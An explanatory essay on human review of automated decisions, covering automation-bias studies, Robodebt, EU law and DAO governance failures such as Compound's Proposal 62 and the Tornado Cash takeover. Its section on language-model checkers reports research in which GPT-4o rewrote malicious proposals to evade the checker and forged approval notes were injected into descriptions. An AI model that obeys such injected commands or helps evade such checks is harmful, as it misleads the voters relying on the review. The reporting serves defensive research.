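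Training may not solve the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on using AI. Doctors who saw advice with deliberate errors in half the cases scored 73 per cent for diagnosis, against 85 per cent for those who saw sound advice. The sample was small, but a larger experiment for the European Commission, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul and colleagues, 2025), had a similar result. About 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions with AI recommendations, and they were as likely to follow a system that discriminated as one designed to be fair.

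In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave participants reasoning puzzles and an AI assistant that was sometimes secretly wrong. In the first experiment, access to the assistant raised accuracy by 25 percentage points when its advice was right and lowered it by 15 when the advice was wrong. Paying participants for correct answers and giving them immediate feedback improved their performance, but wrong advice still harmed it.

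The stakes in these experiments were invented, and a welfare officer might be more careful with a real person's money. But an officer may also have less time and less freedom than someone in a laboratory. Amato's first reviewer would have had to break the department's instructions to reach the right answer. It is not certain how much reviewing Michigan did, even after the automatic findings officially ended. John Philo, a lawyer for claimants, told Michigan Public (2016) that the state "continues to auto-adjudicate fraud cases".

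### When reviewers do catch errors

The evidence is more mixed than Green's critique suggests. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands, the last with civil servants. People were no more likely to follow advice from an algorithm than the same advice from a human expert. Perhaps people defer to machines partly because they defer to advice in general, and adding a second human opinion would not solve that either.

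Staff did well in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call workers use a computer-generated risk score to help decide which reports of child neglect to investigate. A technical fault made the system show some wrong scores. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova found that workers were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, although they did not know about the fault. They had talked to the caller and could look up the family's history, so they had grounds for disagreeing with the score.

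A reviewer's information and independence probably matter more than whether the reviewer is alert or well trained. Robodebt's officers had only the averaged income figure and the claimant's old reports, which they were not allowed to trust. The tribunal members who rejected the debts could hear from the claimant and look at the law, and they did not work for the department. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments and found a similar pattern. People and AI together usually did worse than the better of the two alone. Combining them tended to help when the people were better than the AI at the task, and to hurt when the AI was better. So where a program is accurate and has all the relevant facts, adding a reviewer can make decisions worse as well as slower.

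A reviewer also needs time and the power to say no. An office that used to examine 20,000 files a year cannot examine that many in a week, and it would be misleading to call its work at that pace a review. Agencies could test their reviews by adding known mistakes to the queue and counting how many the staff catch. Airport security services already do this by inserting images of weapons into scans of real luggage.

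Someone must also be able to change the rule when it keeps producing the same mistake. Swiss councils naturalised more applicants after courts upheld appeals against their decisions, but Robodebt continued despite the tribunal's rulings because the department treated each one as an isolated case. Suspending the whole program after the first few rulings would have been quicker and cheaper than having a person check every debt, and it would have protected people who never appealed.

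Some of the work does not need human judgement. A program could have requested fortnightly pay records from every employer and raised no debt until they arrived. That would have prevented many false debts without an officer reading each file, though people whose employers had closed or kept poor records would still have needed somebody to talk to.

### What the law requires

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that Australia consider a single legal framework for automated government decisions, under which people would have a clear way to seek review, departments would explain their systems in plain language, and independent experts could examine the rules and algorithms. It also proposed a body to audit such systems. Publishing the rules would have exposed the averaging before the first letter went out. Carney concludes in *Access to Welfare Justice after the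 Robodebt Royal Commission* that the reforms so far protect individual rights better than before but do little about the structural causes of such schemes.

Since 2018, Article 22 of the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, has given people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It exempts decisions that a contract requires, that the person has explicitly agreed to, or that EU or national law authorises. In the first two cases, the person can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. In the third, the authorising law must contain suitable safeguards, which the article does not specify. A European government could therefore still legislate for automatic welfare debts, although courts could review whether its safeguards were good enough.

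In the *SCHUFA* case in December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice narrowed a loophole in Article 22. The word "solely" had seemed to let an organisation avoid the rule by having an employee approve whatever the computer produced. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated scores for banks and argued that only the banks made decisions. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to lend. Otherwise the applicant would have no protection, because the bank might not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score and SCHUFA would have no duty to explain. By the same reasoning, Article 22 still applies when an official nearly always follows a program's output.

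The EU AI Act of 2024 is meant to make human review effective as well as available. Article 14 requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can understand their limits, override their output and stop them. It names automation bias as something reviewers must be aware of. Organisations that use these systems must choose reviewers with the necessary competence, training and authority. The high-risk category includes systems that public authorities use to grant, reduce or reclaim welfare benefits.

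Those duties were due to start in August 2026. A July amendment, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as welfare and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The duties might not have covered Robodebt anyway, because the Act's preamble excludes programs that only carry out rules written by people, and Robodebt's central calculation was a division sum. Article 22 of the GDPR does not exclude such programs.

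## Compound: how a token vote becomes a transaction, and a mistake that passed

At Compound, a lending service on the Ethereum blockchain, members vote on the exact instructions that a program then carries out. Robodebt's software, by contrast, applied a method that neither voters nor parliament had approved. People deposit digital money with Compound to earn interest, and others borrow it against collateral. Deposits stood at $18.5 billion in October 2021, according to *Compound Treasury Updates, COMP Bug Fix, Dynamic Risk Parameters* (2021) in the service's newsletter, Compound Digest. Members, who hold the governance token COMP, can vote to change the terms of lending, add currencies or replace the programs that run the service.

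Many other DAOs have copied Compound's voting design, as the programming school RareSkills explains. Developers no longer need to write their own version. *How to set up on-chain governance*, a guide from the security company OpenZeppelin, which has audited Compound, offers ready-made code that works with Compound's delay program.

### From proposal to transaction

According to Compound's documentation, a member needs 25,000 COMP to make a proposal. Members can use their own tokens or votes delegated by others, who keep their tokens. Someone with less can lock up 100 COMP to publish a draft, which becomes a formal proposal once supporters have delegated 25,000 votes to it.

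A proposal consists of a description in ordinary language and one or more instructions. Each instruction specifies a program on the blockchain, a function to run, its inputs and any money to send. Only the instructions have an effect, so a false or careless description does not change what the program does. The proposer has to finish the encoding before anyone votes, whereas in Maine a department did much of it after the vote.

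Members then have two days to study the proposal. When this voting delay ends, the program records how many votes each address has. Only those votes count, so tokens bought later can't be used in the same vote.

Voting lasts three days. A proposal passes if it gets more votes for than against and at least 400,000 votes in favour. This quorum is 4 per cent of the 10 million COMP in existence. In October 2025 a proposal about the group that holds Compound's emergency powers won 644,480 votes, well over the quorum, but failed because 733,730 votes went against it, according to Compound's page on the voting site Tally.

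After a successful vote, anyone can move the proposal into the queue of a separate program called the Timelock. The programmer cursedid0l points out in a published walk-through of the code that the Timelock, not the voting program, has administrative control over the lending service. A proposal therefore has to wait in the queue for two days before it can take effect.

Then anyone, whether the proposer, another member or a stranger, can trigger execution by sending a transaction and paying the network's fee. The instructions are the same whoever sends it. An official who dislikes the result cannot block it by doing nothing, as Maine's health department did.

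Until execution, the proposer can cancel the proposal. Anyone else can cancel it if the proposer's votes have fallen below 25,000, so proposers have to keep their backing until the proposal takes effect.

Suppose a member with 30,000 votes proposes to pay an auditor 500 COMP.

| Time | What happens | Numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, noon | The member submits one instruction, to send 500 COMP to the auditor's address | 30,000 votes, which is above the threshold |
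| Wednesday, noon | The program records everyone's votes, and voting opens | A holder of 60,000 COMP can cast 60,000 votes, even after selling the tokens on Thursday |
| Saturday, noon | Voting closes | 450,000 for and 150,000 against, so the proposal passes. With 390,000 for and none against, it would have failed |
| Saturday, 1 p.m. | A stranger puts the proposal in the queue | The two-day delay starts now |
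| Monday, 1 p.m. | Someone triggers execution, and the auditor receives the money | Seven days and one hour after the proposal |

### Proposal 62

In 2021 Compound was paying COMP to lenders and borrowers as an incentive to use the service. Both received it at the same rate within each market, meaning the deposits and loans in one currency. As a result, in some markets the COMP that borrowers received was worth more than the interest on their loans, so people made money by borrowing.

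Tyler Loewen, a developer in the Compound community, wrote a new version of the Comptroller, the program that calculated these payments. It allowed separate rates for lenders and borrowers and fixed three older bugs. In Proposal 62, *Split COMP rewards distribution and bug fixes* (2021), Loewen credited four other developers and Compound Labs, the company that created the service, with help or review. The new code had also run on a test network for nearly a month.

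Proposal 62 contained only two instructions, which together replaced the old Comptroller with the new one. Voters could read them in a minute, but to learn whether the new Comptroller worked, they had to read its code or trust somebody who had. The proposal passed by 729,781 votes to none and took effect on 29 September 2021.

Some customers soon found that they could claim far more COMP than they had earned. Rekt, a website that covers losses in digital finance, credits the programmer Kurt Barry with finding the cause. In two places the code had a "greater than" sign where it needed "greater than or equal to".

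The Comptroller kept an index for each market, a running total of the COMP it had paid per unit of deposit or loan. The index started at 10 to the power of 36, treated here as 1 for simplicity. To calculate a payment, the program subtracted the index at the customer's last payment from the current index, then multiplied the difference by the size of the deposit or loan. If the index had risen from 1 to 1.2, the customer earned 0.2 COMP for each unit.

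Some customers had lent or borrowed before their market had an index, so the program had a 0 on file for them. It should have replaced that 0 with the starting value of 1. But the new code did so only if the market's index was greater than 1, and the upgrade had just set the index in these markets to exactly 1, so the 0 stayed. The program then calculated 1 − 0 = 1 instead of 1 − 1 = 0, and paid out rewards for a period in which nobody had earned any.

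The developers had tested the upgrade. *Split Test Case*, a page of their code changes and comments, lists a check that rewards accrued properly afterward. They later added a test that ran various accounts through the faulty upgrade and the repair.

Unlike the officers who approved Robodebts, Compound's voters had all the information they needed to find the mistake, and they had it for at least a week. Most of them stood to lose money if the code was wrong. Either few of them read the program closely or those who did missed the one-character error. According to Compound's account of its own turnout, members' workload has since grown from about five proposals a month in earlier years to about ten.

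### Nine days to stop the payments

Robert Leshner, Compound's founder, said on the first evening that no administrator could switch off the payments and that any change would take seven days. The Comptroller held 280,000 COMP, worth about $80 million, according to The Block's *Compound bug leaves $80 million in COMP at risk of being misrewarded* (2021).

Compound's Pause Guardian, a group with emergency powers, could suspend new deposits, borrowing, transfers and liquidations (forced sales of a borrower's collateral), but not payments of COMP. An earlier version of the voting program let a guardian cancel any proposal before execution, according to an audit by OpenZeppelin (2020). The version in use in 2021 had no such role. That power would probably not have helped, because nobody noticed the bug until the proposal had taken effect.

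Within hours, a developer known as Arr00 submitted Proposal 63, which would have temporarily turned off all COMP payments. The problem, according to Index Coop's *[MGC Decision] COMP-63 & COMP-64*, was that other services, such as Yearn, claimed COMP automatically when their own customers made a transaction, and those transactions would have failed. Index Coop had COMP votes of its own, and the committee that decided how to cast them opposed Proposal 63 by three to one, with one abstention. The proposal still passed, by 1,045,810 votes to 162,221, but Arr00 cancelled it on 6 October.

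Loewen had meanwhile written Proposal 64, which fixed the calculation and let customers outside the six affected markets keep claiming COMP. It passed by 1,037,107 votes to none. Compound Digest dates its execution to 8 October, nine days after the mistake, while Blockworks' *Leading DeFi Protocol Compound Leaked Over $100 Million in Rewards* dates it to 9 October.

During the wait, COMP kept flowing into the Comptroller from the main reserve. By the end, about 490,000 COMP had been at risk, including more than 200,000 that had arrived after the bug took effect. The table values each COMP at about $300, the price at the time.

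| What happened to the COMP | Amount | Approximate value |
|---|---|---|
| Customers claimed it and gave it back | 163,000 | $50 million |
| Nobody claimed it | 130,000 | $40 million |
| Customers claimed it and had not returned it by mid-October | 200,000 | $60 million |

Customers' deposits were safe, and the loss fell on holders of COMP, whose tokens now represented a smaller share of the total in circulation.

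Compound depended on goodwill to get the money back. Leshner at first threatened to report people to the US tax authority if they kept it, but two hours later he called this "a bone-headed tweet" (Fortune, 2021). Tally, the company behind the voting site, noted in its newsletter that many recipients had just been lucky and that it was unclear whether they had any legal duty to return the excess. Loewen's next proposal, number 65, cancelled excess COMP that customers had not yet claimed. For COMP they had already claimed, the program could only record what each customer owed. Compound could not recover these payments even though they were plainly mistaken, whereas Australia's government had been able to seize a tax refund for a debt that did not exist.

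The week-long procedure is meant to stop anyone from rushing through a harmful change. Repairs took just as long because the code does not check whether a proposal is a repair or a theft. Tally suggested that shorter delays might make sense for services like this one because a few large holders still had most of the votes, which made a hostile takeover less likely. In 2024, an attacker bought enough COMP to win a vote, which weakens that argument.

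Less than a year later, in August 2022, Compound's members approved a faulty upgrade to the program that supplies its prices, and the repair again needed at least seven days. Boardroom, another company that follows votes in DAOs, reported that members then considered adding a formal process for improvement proposals alongside the binding votes.

### Aave's frozen loans

In May 2023 a vote at Aave, a competitor of Compound, stopped customers from moving their money. Gauntlet (2023), a firm that advises lending services on risk, had proposed new interest rates for an older version of Aave that ran on the Ethereum, Polygon and Avalanche blockchains. Members first approved the plan in a non-binding poll. Gauntlet then disclosed that the table in the poll contained errors, including an unintended change to the rate for ether. It considered a second poll but decided that this would burden members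 too much, so it submitted the intended version for the binding vote as Proposal 224.

Proposal 224 passed, and the new rates caused no trouble, but the small programs that stored them did not work with the Polygon version of Aave. Aave had to call these programs before every deposit, loan, repayment or withdrawal. They were compatible with the Ethereum version, but the Polygon version sent its requests in a slightly different format, so every request failed, along with the customer's transaction. BGD Labs (2023), which develops software for Aave, explained the fault on Aave's forum. It affected four currencies, including ether and a token that tracks bitcoin. The amount stuck was around $110 million according to Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Around $110 million "stuck" in Aave protocol on Polygon*, and $120 million according to CoinDesk (2023).

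The money was not at risk of theft, but borrowers could still lose part of their collateral in a liquidation if prices moved against them. They could not repay a loan in any of the four currencies to prevent this, and could only add collateral in a currency that still worked.

Aave had a Guardian, a group of key holders with emergency powers, but on Polygon it could only pause the whole service. BGD Labs advised against this because a pause would also have stopped borrowers from adding collateral. Only another vote could fix the problem. BGD Labs expected that to take about seven days: one before voting opened, three for the vote, one for the execution delay on Ethereum and two for a further delay on Polygon. According to Aave's forum digest, *Week of May 15, 2023*, members approved the repair, Proposal 230, in a vote that ended on 23 May. The service went back to normal after the delays.

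An execution delay is meant to give customers time to withdraw before a change they dislike. At Aave, customers with frozen deposits could not withdraw until Proposal 230 took effect, so its three-day delay gave them little protection and prolonged the problem.

The Avalanche version had the same incompatibility as the one on Polygon but kept working. On Avalanche the Guardian carried out approved changes by hand, so the mistake did not spread there automatically. The Guardian's members may have spotted the problem, or they may not have made the change yet.

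### Delays and key holders at 48 organisations

Compound's two-day delay is fairly typical of organisations that have a delay, but many have none. Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues compared the voting rules of 48 DAOs by reading their code and documentation in *On Exercising Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (2026). They chose the DAOs on Ethereum with the largest treasuries in May 2024, excluding those closed to the public and those that had not voted in the previous six months. Some of these DAOs may have changed their rules since.

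Half of the 48 vote on-chain, as Compound does, meaning members vote through a program on the blockchain that can carry out the result. Nine of these 24 have no execution delay, so a proposal can take effect as soon as it passes. The other 15 wait one to three days.

The remaining 24 vote off-chain. Members sign their votes with the keys to their digital wallets, and a website called Snapshot counts them. Signing is free, while an on-chain vote costs a network fee. But the count cannot move any money, so a few well-known members have to do that with a multisig, a shared wallet that can be used only when enough of its key holders approve. The vote does not technically bind these members, so they can cancel a decision by not carrying it out. Tally's *Onchain Governance* presents removing the dependence on them as the main advantage of on-chain voting.

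Key holders who execute a vote can catch mistakes like the one in Proposal 62 if they read and understand the code. They can also refuse to carry out the vote, as Governor LePage's administration did. SuperRare, an art marketplace in the survey, tries to make its key holders accountable by electing them and checking their identities, so that anyone who abuses the role could face prosecution.

SuperRare and a trading service called Cow Protocol also use a method that reduces the key holders' role. Anyone can report the result of an off-chain vote and back the report with a deposit. If nobody objects, the program accepts it. Anyone who objects must also put down a deposit, and members of a different DAO then decide who is right. The loser forfeits the deposit. This removes the need to trust a few insiders, but it gives another DAO the final decision on disputed results.

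Free voting seems to attract more people. Uniswap, a currency exchange, holds an off-chain poll before each binding on-chain vote. Pahari and colleagues found that more members took part in the polls, but that far more votes were cast in the binding round because big holders turned out for it. An organisation can therefore look more or less democratic depending on whether one counts people or tokens.

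Fifteen of the 48 DAOs have no person or group that can stop a bad proposal. Presumably all 15 vote on-chain, since key holders at the off-chain organisations can always refuse to act. In these 15 DAOs, the result of a vote will take effect even if someone controlled the vote or people noticed an honest mistake too late.

### Vetoes written into the program

Eleven of the on-chain organisations in the survey have a designated body with a veto. In software, a veto is a function that deletes a proposal from the queue, and only certain addresses can run it. Members know in advance who holds this power, and the program can limit it precisely.

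ENS, an organisation that manages names on Ethereum much as others manage web addresses, has a Security Council of eight people. Any four of them can cancel a proposal in the queue, but the council cannot make or change proposals. This power expires after two years, and after a short grace period anyone can run a function that removes it for good. According to ENS DAO's *[EP 6.45] [Social] Renewal of the Security Council*, members renewed the power in 2026 because the treasury was still large compared with the number of votes members usually cast, which makes the organisation a tempting target.

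Compound restored a veto after the 2024 attack. Members gave it to the community multisig, the group that already held the emergency pause (cylon, PGov and RexShinka, 2025). This veto also has an expiry date, and members missed it. According to the renewal proposal on Compound's voting page, the power had already lapsed on 11 September 2025. Compound's procedure takes about a week, so nobody could have vetoed a proposal for at least that long. In February 2026 members extended the veto to February 2030. Compound Foundation's *Extend Proposal Guardian Role for the Community Multisig* (2026) describes the veto as covering proposals that are "malicious or technically unsound", so the multisig may use it against errors as well as capture.

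A veto may not apply everywhere a decision takes effect. When Compound expanded to Polygon, OpenZeppelin (2023) warned that if a faulty transaction entered the queue there, anyone could execute it and Compound could not stop it.

Organisations use the time between a vote and its execution to cancel proposals. Pahari and colleagues count nine that Aave cancelled after they had passed. They also see a drawback, because whoever can cancel a malicious proposal can cancel any other proposal too.

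### What a delay buys and what it costs

OpenZeppelin (2019) audited Compound's Timelock before Compound had token votes, and the minimum wait was already two days. The delay gives members a last chance to find a mistake and lets customers leave before a change they dislike takes effect. RareSkills argues that the delay also discourages extreme proposals, because a proposer who provokes a mass withdrawal damages the service. Customers of the nine organisations without a delay lack this protection.

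The chance to leave is useful even if nobody can cancel the proposal, but someone has to understand the danger in time, and nobody did with Proposal 62. The execution delay prevented none of the loss. It then added two days to the repair, which would have needed two days of review and three of voting anyway.

Tally discussed a faster route for emergencies, with a shorter wait and a higher threshold for approval. Proposal 64 would have qualified easily, with over a million votes and no opposition. But a threshold high enough to stop an attacker who had bought or borrowed many tokens might also block most ordinary repairs. A member of Compound's forum suggested a rollback that the community could trigger to undo a flawed proposal. This would have restored the old Comptroller sooner, but would not have recovered COMP that customers had already taken.

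Letting a few people stop a program at once, while everything else waits for a slow vote, can cause harm. Proposal 63 would have broken other services, and a pause at Aave would have left borrowers unable to protect themselves. Compound sensibly limits its Pause Guardian, which can never prevent customers from repaying loans or withdrawing deposits. If the Guardian had also been able to pause COMP payments, it could have stopped most of the losses in 2021 without trapping anyone's money, although services like Yearn might still have had trouble.

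In December 2025 Compound's members backed a plan to speed up routine changes. The off-chain vote was unanimous, with 819,391 votes in favour, according to DefiLlama, a data service. Compound's proposal describes a council of five organisations, including Gauntlet and two security firms, that can approve a change if three of them agree. COMP holders then have three days to block it with 400,000 votes. If they don't, it takes effect a day later, so the process could take about four days, or longer if opposition builds up. A change therefore passes by default unless members act to stop it, the reverse of the usual process. The plan starts with market settings on three smaller networks. Replacing a whole program, as Proposal 62 did, would still require a full vote.

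## Tornado Cash: voters approved one thing and the program did another

Compound ran the code its members had approved, including an unintentional mistake. At Tornado Cash in May 2023, members approved one program, but an attacker replaced it with another before it ran. Tornado Cash is a mixer on Ethereum, a service that lets people deposit digital money from one address and withdraw it at another with no visible link between the two. The US Treasury had sanctioned it the previous August. To vote, members first lock a governance token called TORN in a vault.

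The attacker proposed to penalise some relayers, the operators who process withdrawals for a fee, for cheating. According to Rekt's *Tornado Cash Governance*, the code supposedly used the same logic as an earlier proposal, but it added one function that could delete the whole program. The attacker named the function "emergencyStop", which sounds like a safety feature. Members approved the proposal, and on 20 May the attacker took control of the organisation.

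### Why approval did not fix the instructions

A proposal at Tornado Cash is a program stored at an address on the blockchain. Members vote on the address, and if the proposal passes, the voting program runs whatever code is there at the time, with the organisation's full powers. The attacker could therefore still replace the code after members had approved it.

The contents of such an address do not normally change. Ethereum calculates a new program's address from its creator's address and a running count of what that creator has made, so each new program gets a fresh address. But the creator can itself be a program, and there was a way to delete such a program and rebuild it at its old address with its count reset. 0xvj (2023), in *tornado cash goveranance takeover*, explains how the attacker used this:

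1. The attacker set up a builder program, which published the harmless proposal at a certain address.
2. Members read the proposal and approved that address.
3. The attacker deleted the proposal with the emergencyStop function, then deleted the builder.
4. The attacker rebuilt the builder at its old address, which reset its count.
5. The builder published a new, harmful program. Because the creator and the count were the same as before, the program got the address that members had approved.
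6. The attacker triggered execution.

The new code credited 10,000 TORN to each of a set of empty addresses that the attacker had registered in the vault a week earlier. Observers had noticed the registrations but dismissed them as a failed attack. The addresses now held 1.2 million votes, against about 700,000 for everyone else.

### The losses and the return of control

The attacker could withdraw TORN from the voting vault and sell it, but could not reach the roughly $275 million in the mixer's pools. Estimates of the loss range from $750,000 to more than $2 million. Behnke (2023) counted 483,000 stolen TORN and valued them at the market price, at about $2.17 million in total. The price of TORN halved after the attack, so the attacker probably got much less. Fortune (2023) reported that the attacker had sold about 470,000 TORN and put 572 ether, worth over $1 million, through Tornado Cash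 to hide the trail.

The attacker then proposed to undo most of the changes. With a majority of fake votes, the attacker could have passed or blocked anything, and a member known as Tornadosaurus-Hex remarked that "we don't even have a choice in regards to this proposal". The proposal passed on 26 May, and any member could then put it into effect. Members regained control of their organisation because the attacker chose to return it. The attacker's motive is unclear, though Rekt suggested that it might have been to raise the price of the remaining TORN before selling it.

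### Nothing compares the description with the code

The swap at Tornado Cash was unusually elaborate. An attacker can often achieve the same result by describing a proposal falsely, because nothing in the system checks that the description voters read matches the instructions the machine runs.

In July 2022 someone tried this at YAM, a financial service whose treasury held more than $3 million, according to The Block's *Yam Finance thwarts governance attack aimed at hijacking its treasury* (2022). The attacker copied the description of an earlier proposal, about returning rewards to the organisation, and attached code that would have handed over control of the treasury. The attacker had also bought enough tokens to meet the quorum alone, so the description only had to keep other members from looking closely and voting against the proposal.

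Outside security researchers spotted the proposal and warned YAM's guardians. By then the attacker had sold the tokens, so under a rule that YAM shared with Compound, anyone could cancel the proposal. The guardians canceled it on 9 July without using their emergency powers.

An official who applies a law works from the text that voters or legislators adopted. If someone had slipped a new clause into Maine's Medicaid measure after the vote, the first lawyer in the health department to read it would have had good reason not to apply it. On a blockchain, a stranger can trigger execution without reading anything. However, YAM's code was visible on the blockchain before the vote ended, so outsiders could warn others about it, whereas people outside a government department seldom see its instructions before they take effect.

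Human review also fails if the reviewer cannot see the real instructions. In 2025 thieves took $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit by tampering with the web page where its staff approved transfers. Trail of Bits' *Implement EIP-7730 today* (2025) explains that the thieves changed the destination and switched one setting from 0 to 1, which let their own code run with the wallet's powers. Most people would have found the change nearly impossible to detect in the strings of digits that wallets display. Several people had to approve the transfer, but they all saw the same false information.

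### How often descriptions and code differ

In *Demystifying the DAO Governance Process*, Ma, Jiang and colleagues (2024) made the first large attempt to measure the gap between what proposals describe and what their code does. They collected about 122,000 proposals from 16,427 DAOs on nine blockchains. Most came from a platform that does not support descriptions, which left 25,051 proposals whose descriptions could be compared with their code.

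They trained a language model to find the sentences in a description that referred to code, and used grammar software to extract the action, its object and details such as amounts. They then translated each proposal's instructions into function names and inputs, and checked whether the description mentioned each one. By this test, the description and code did not match in 22,515 proposals, or 90 per cent. The paper's abstract gives "over 60%", which seems to refer to the 16,497 proposals that had code but no description of it.

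Neither figure measures how often proposals deceived voters. Another 2,651 proposals had a description but no code, so they could not do anything unexpected. A proposal also failed the check if its description omitted a single input or gave it only through a link. Ma and colleagues found no description that explicitly ruled out something the code did. Their result means members usually could not tell from the description what they were voting for, which makes it easier for a dishonest proposal to pass unnoticed.

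In 2025 the same team published a revised study, *Understanding Security Issues in the DAO Governance Process*, limited to 3,348 DAOs with real voting activity, and the share barely changed. Cai, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, used a more forgiving test and got a much lower figure. Two experts read 3,864 proposals that had taken effect on Ethereum and marked a mismatch only if the code did something a reader could not find in the description or infer from it.

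| Comparison | Proposals | Share that did not match |
|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues, 2024 | 25,051 | 90 per cent |
| Ma and colleagues, 2025, active DAOs only | 35,518 | 91.5 per cent |
| Cai and colleagues, 2026, read by experts | 3,864 | 23 per cent |
| Cai and colleagues, 2026, flagged by software and confirmed by people | 10,190 | 5 per cent |

The drop from about 90 to 23 per cent is probably due more to the different test than to better habits. The wider scan's figure of only 5 per cent is harder to explain, because the software missed very few mismatches in the set the experts read. The true share of misleading descriptions is therefore uncertain.

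In the scan, Cai and colleagues judged 475 of the 544 mismatches that people confirmed to be careless and 69 to be malicious. In one malicious case, at Pepe Cash, the description said 4 trillion tokens would go to a marketing wallet, but the code sent 12.6 trillion to the attacker. In another, at Fei, the description repeated the terms of a routine trade that members had approved before, but the code changed who controlled the organisation's programs. At Aggregated Finance, the entire description of a transfer of 90 ether was the letter "a".

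Cai and colleagues also found mismatches in 26 of 33 known attacks on DAOs, with losses of about $201 million. Most of that presumably comes from Beanstalk, which suffered $182 million in damage when an attacker combined a misleading proposal with borrowed votes.

### Fixing the code before the vote

The simplest remedy for what happened at Tornado Cash is to record a fingerprint of the code, a short value that changes if anyone alters the program. Reflexer Labs' *DS Pause* describes a delay program that will not execute a proposal if the code no longer matches the fingerprint recorded at scheduling. ChainSecurity's *Sky Protego Audit* reports that Sky, a lending organisation formerly called MakerDAO, also records a fingerprint for each proposal it schedules. Scheduling comes after the vote, so an organisation that wants to protect the vote should record the fingerprint when a member submits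 the proposal.

Ethereum closed the specific route the attacker used in March 2024. Since then, a program can delete itself completely only in the transaction that created it (rya-sge, 2024, *EIP-6780, selfdestruct, we won't miss you*). This exception would not help an attacker, because a proposal has to exist for days while members vote.

Fixed code can still have effects that voters do not expect. It may call another program that has since changed, or calculate a payment from the price on the day it runs. It may also be harmful from the start. In February 2024, Tornado Cash users learned that a later proposal had contained hidden code for the service's website. SoS-VO's *Malicious Code in Tornado Cash Governance Proposal Puts User Funds at Risk* reported that, for nearly two months, this code had sent copies of users' deposit notes to a private server. Anyone with such a note can withdraw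 the deposit. Risky Business News' *Backdoor code found in Tornado Cash* (2024) reported that one of the project's developers had added the code.

Some developers also want to tie the readable text to the instructions. In 2026 the Ethereum Foundation and several wallet companies introduced a standard called Clear Signing to make readable transactions the default (Bankless' *Ethereum's fix for blind signing*). *AgentDAO* (2025) describes software that writes a proposal's instructions from a plain-language request. This could help honest proposers who cannot program, but dishonest ones would not use it.

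### Simulating the effects

A simulation shows voters what a proposal would do. Cai and colleagues copy the state of the blockchain just after someone submits a proposal, cast votes in the copy from the addresses of past voters, move the clock forward past the delays and execute the proposal. They then list every payment and change it made. This worked for 9,098 of 10,190 proposals, or 89 per cent. Most of the rest depended on outside data or used unusual voting rules.

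Tally shows simulations of some proposals, but the proposer supplies them and could falsify them. Independent simulation would have exposed the code at YAM but missed the attack on Tornado Cash, because the harmless program was still in place during the vote. To guard against a swap, an organisation would have to lock the code or run the simulation again just before execution.

### Auditors and alarms

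An experienced auditor would probably have asked why a proposal about relayers needed to delete itself. After the attack, OpenZeppelin (2023) advised reviewers to look for a self-delete function alongside a builder program. But Ronghui Gu, a founder of the security company CertiK, told Fortune that the industry had no practice of auditing every proposal. Gu considered such audits necessary but said they would be slow and expensive.

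Auditors may also look for the wrong things. In *SoK*, Feichtinger, Fritsch and colleagues (2024) compared 28 real incidents at DAOs with the problems that audits had found. The audits focused on flaws in code, while most of the attacks exploited human and economic weaknesses, such as members not paying attention.

Continuous monitoring is cheaper and can be fast. In January 2024, software from the security company BlockSec detected a proposal to take 477 ether, then worth about $1.2 million, from Loot DAO. By BlockSec's own account, it posted a public warning within an hour. Voting was still open, so voters could act on the warning, and the proposal failed five days later.

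### Checking by language model

Language models can read descriptions and code for much less money than auditors, but their answers depend heavily on the prompt. Cai and colleagues first asked eight models directly whether a proposal did anything harmful or hidden that its description left out. They then had the models go through the proposal's simulated actions one by one and quote the words in the description that justified each. The table gives results for five of the models on 144 proposals.

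| Model | Mismatches caught, direct question | Mismatches caught, action by action | False alarms among flagged proposals, action by action |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 47 per cent | 83 per cent | 16 per cent |
| GPT-5.6 | 65 per cent | 92 per cent | 24 per cent |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 68 per cent | 94 per cent | 21 per cent |
| Claude Fable 5 | 35 per cent | 86 per cent | 19 per cent |
| Kimi K3 | 54 per cent | 92 per cent | 38 per cent |

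The finished system adds a stricter rule for risky actions such as payments and changes of control: the description must name an address, an amount or a specific operation, not just refer vaguely to "updating" something. On the 3,864 proposals that experts had read, the system caught 98.3 per cent of the mismatches and missed about 15. Of the proposals it flagged, 81.7 per cent were real mismatches and about 200 were false alarms. Checking a proposal five times with GPT-4o cost about 8 cents.

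These rates come from descriptions whose writers were not trying to fool this checker. Cai and colleagues also had another model, GPT-4o, rewrite malicious descriptions to get past it. About 20 per cent of attempts succeeded when the attacking model knew the general method, and about 30 per cent when it had the exact instructions. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so a current model might do better. Attackers can also hide commands to the checker in the description, such as a forged note of approval. A single forged passage changed the verdict in up to 60 per cent of cases. When the researchers marked off the description as untrusted text, that figure fell to 4 per cent.

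Cai and colleagues recommend using the system to choose which proposals a person should examine. An organisation could instead let the system block proposals automatically, but nearly one in five of the blocked proposals would be harmless. With human review, each false alarm takes a few minutes to dismiss, provided that the reviewer can read the code and the organisation has authorised someone to cancel a proposal that has already passed.

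## Bought votes: from Beanstalk to the attacks of 2026

The Tornado Cash attacker had to deceive other members, who held most of the votes. Someone who can acquire a majority doesn't have to deceive or persuade anyone. At Beanstalk, which issued a digital currency meant to stay worth one dollar, an attacker borrowed a majority of the votes for the length of a single transaction.

### Beanstalk's emergency procedure

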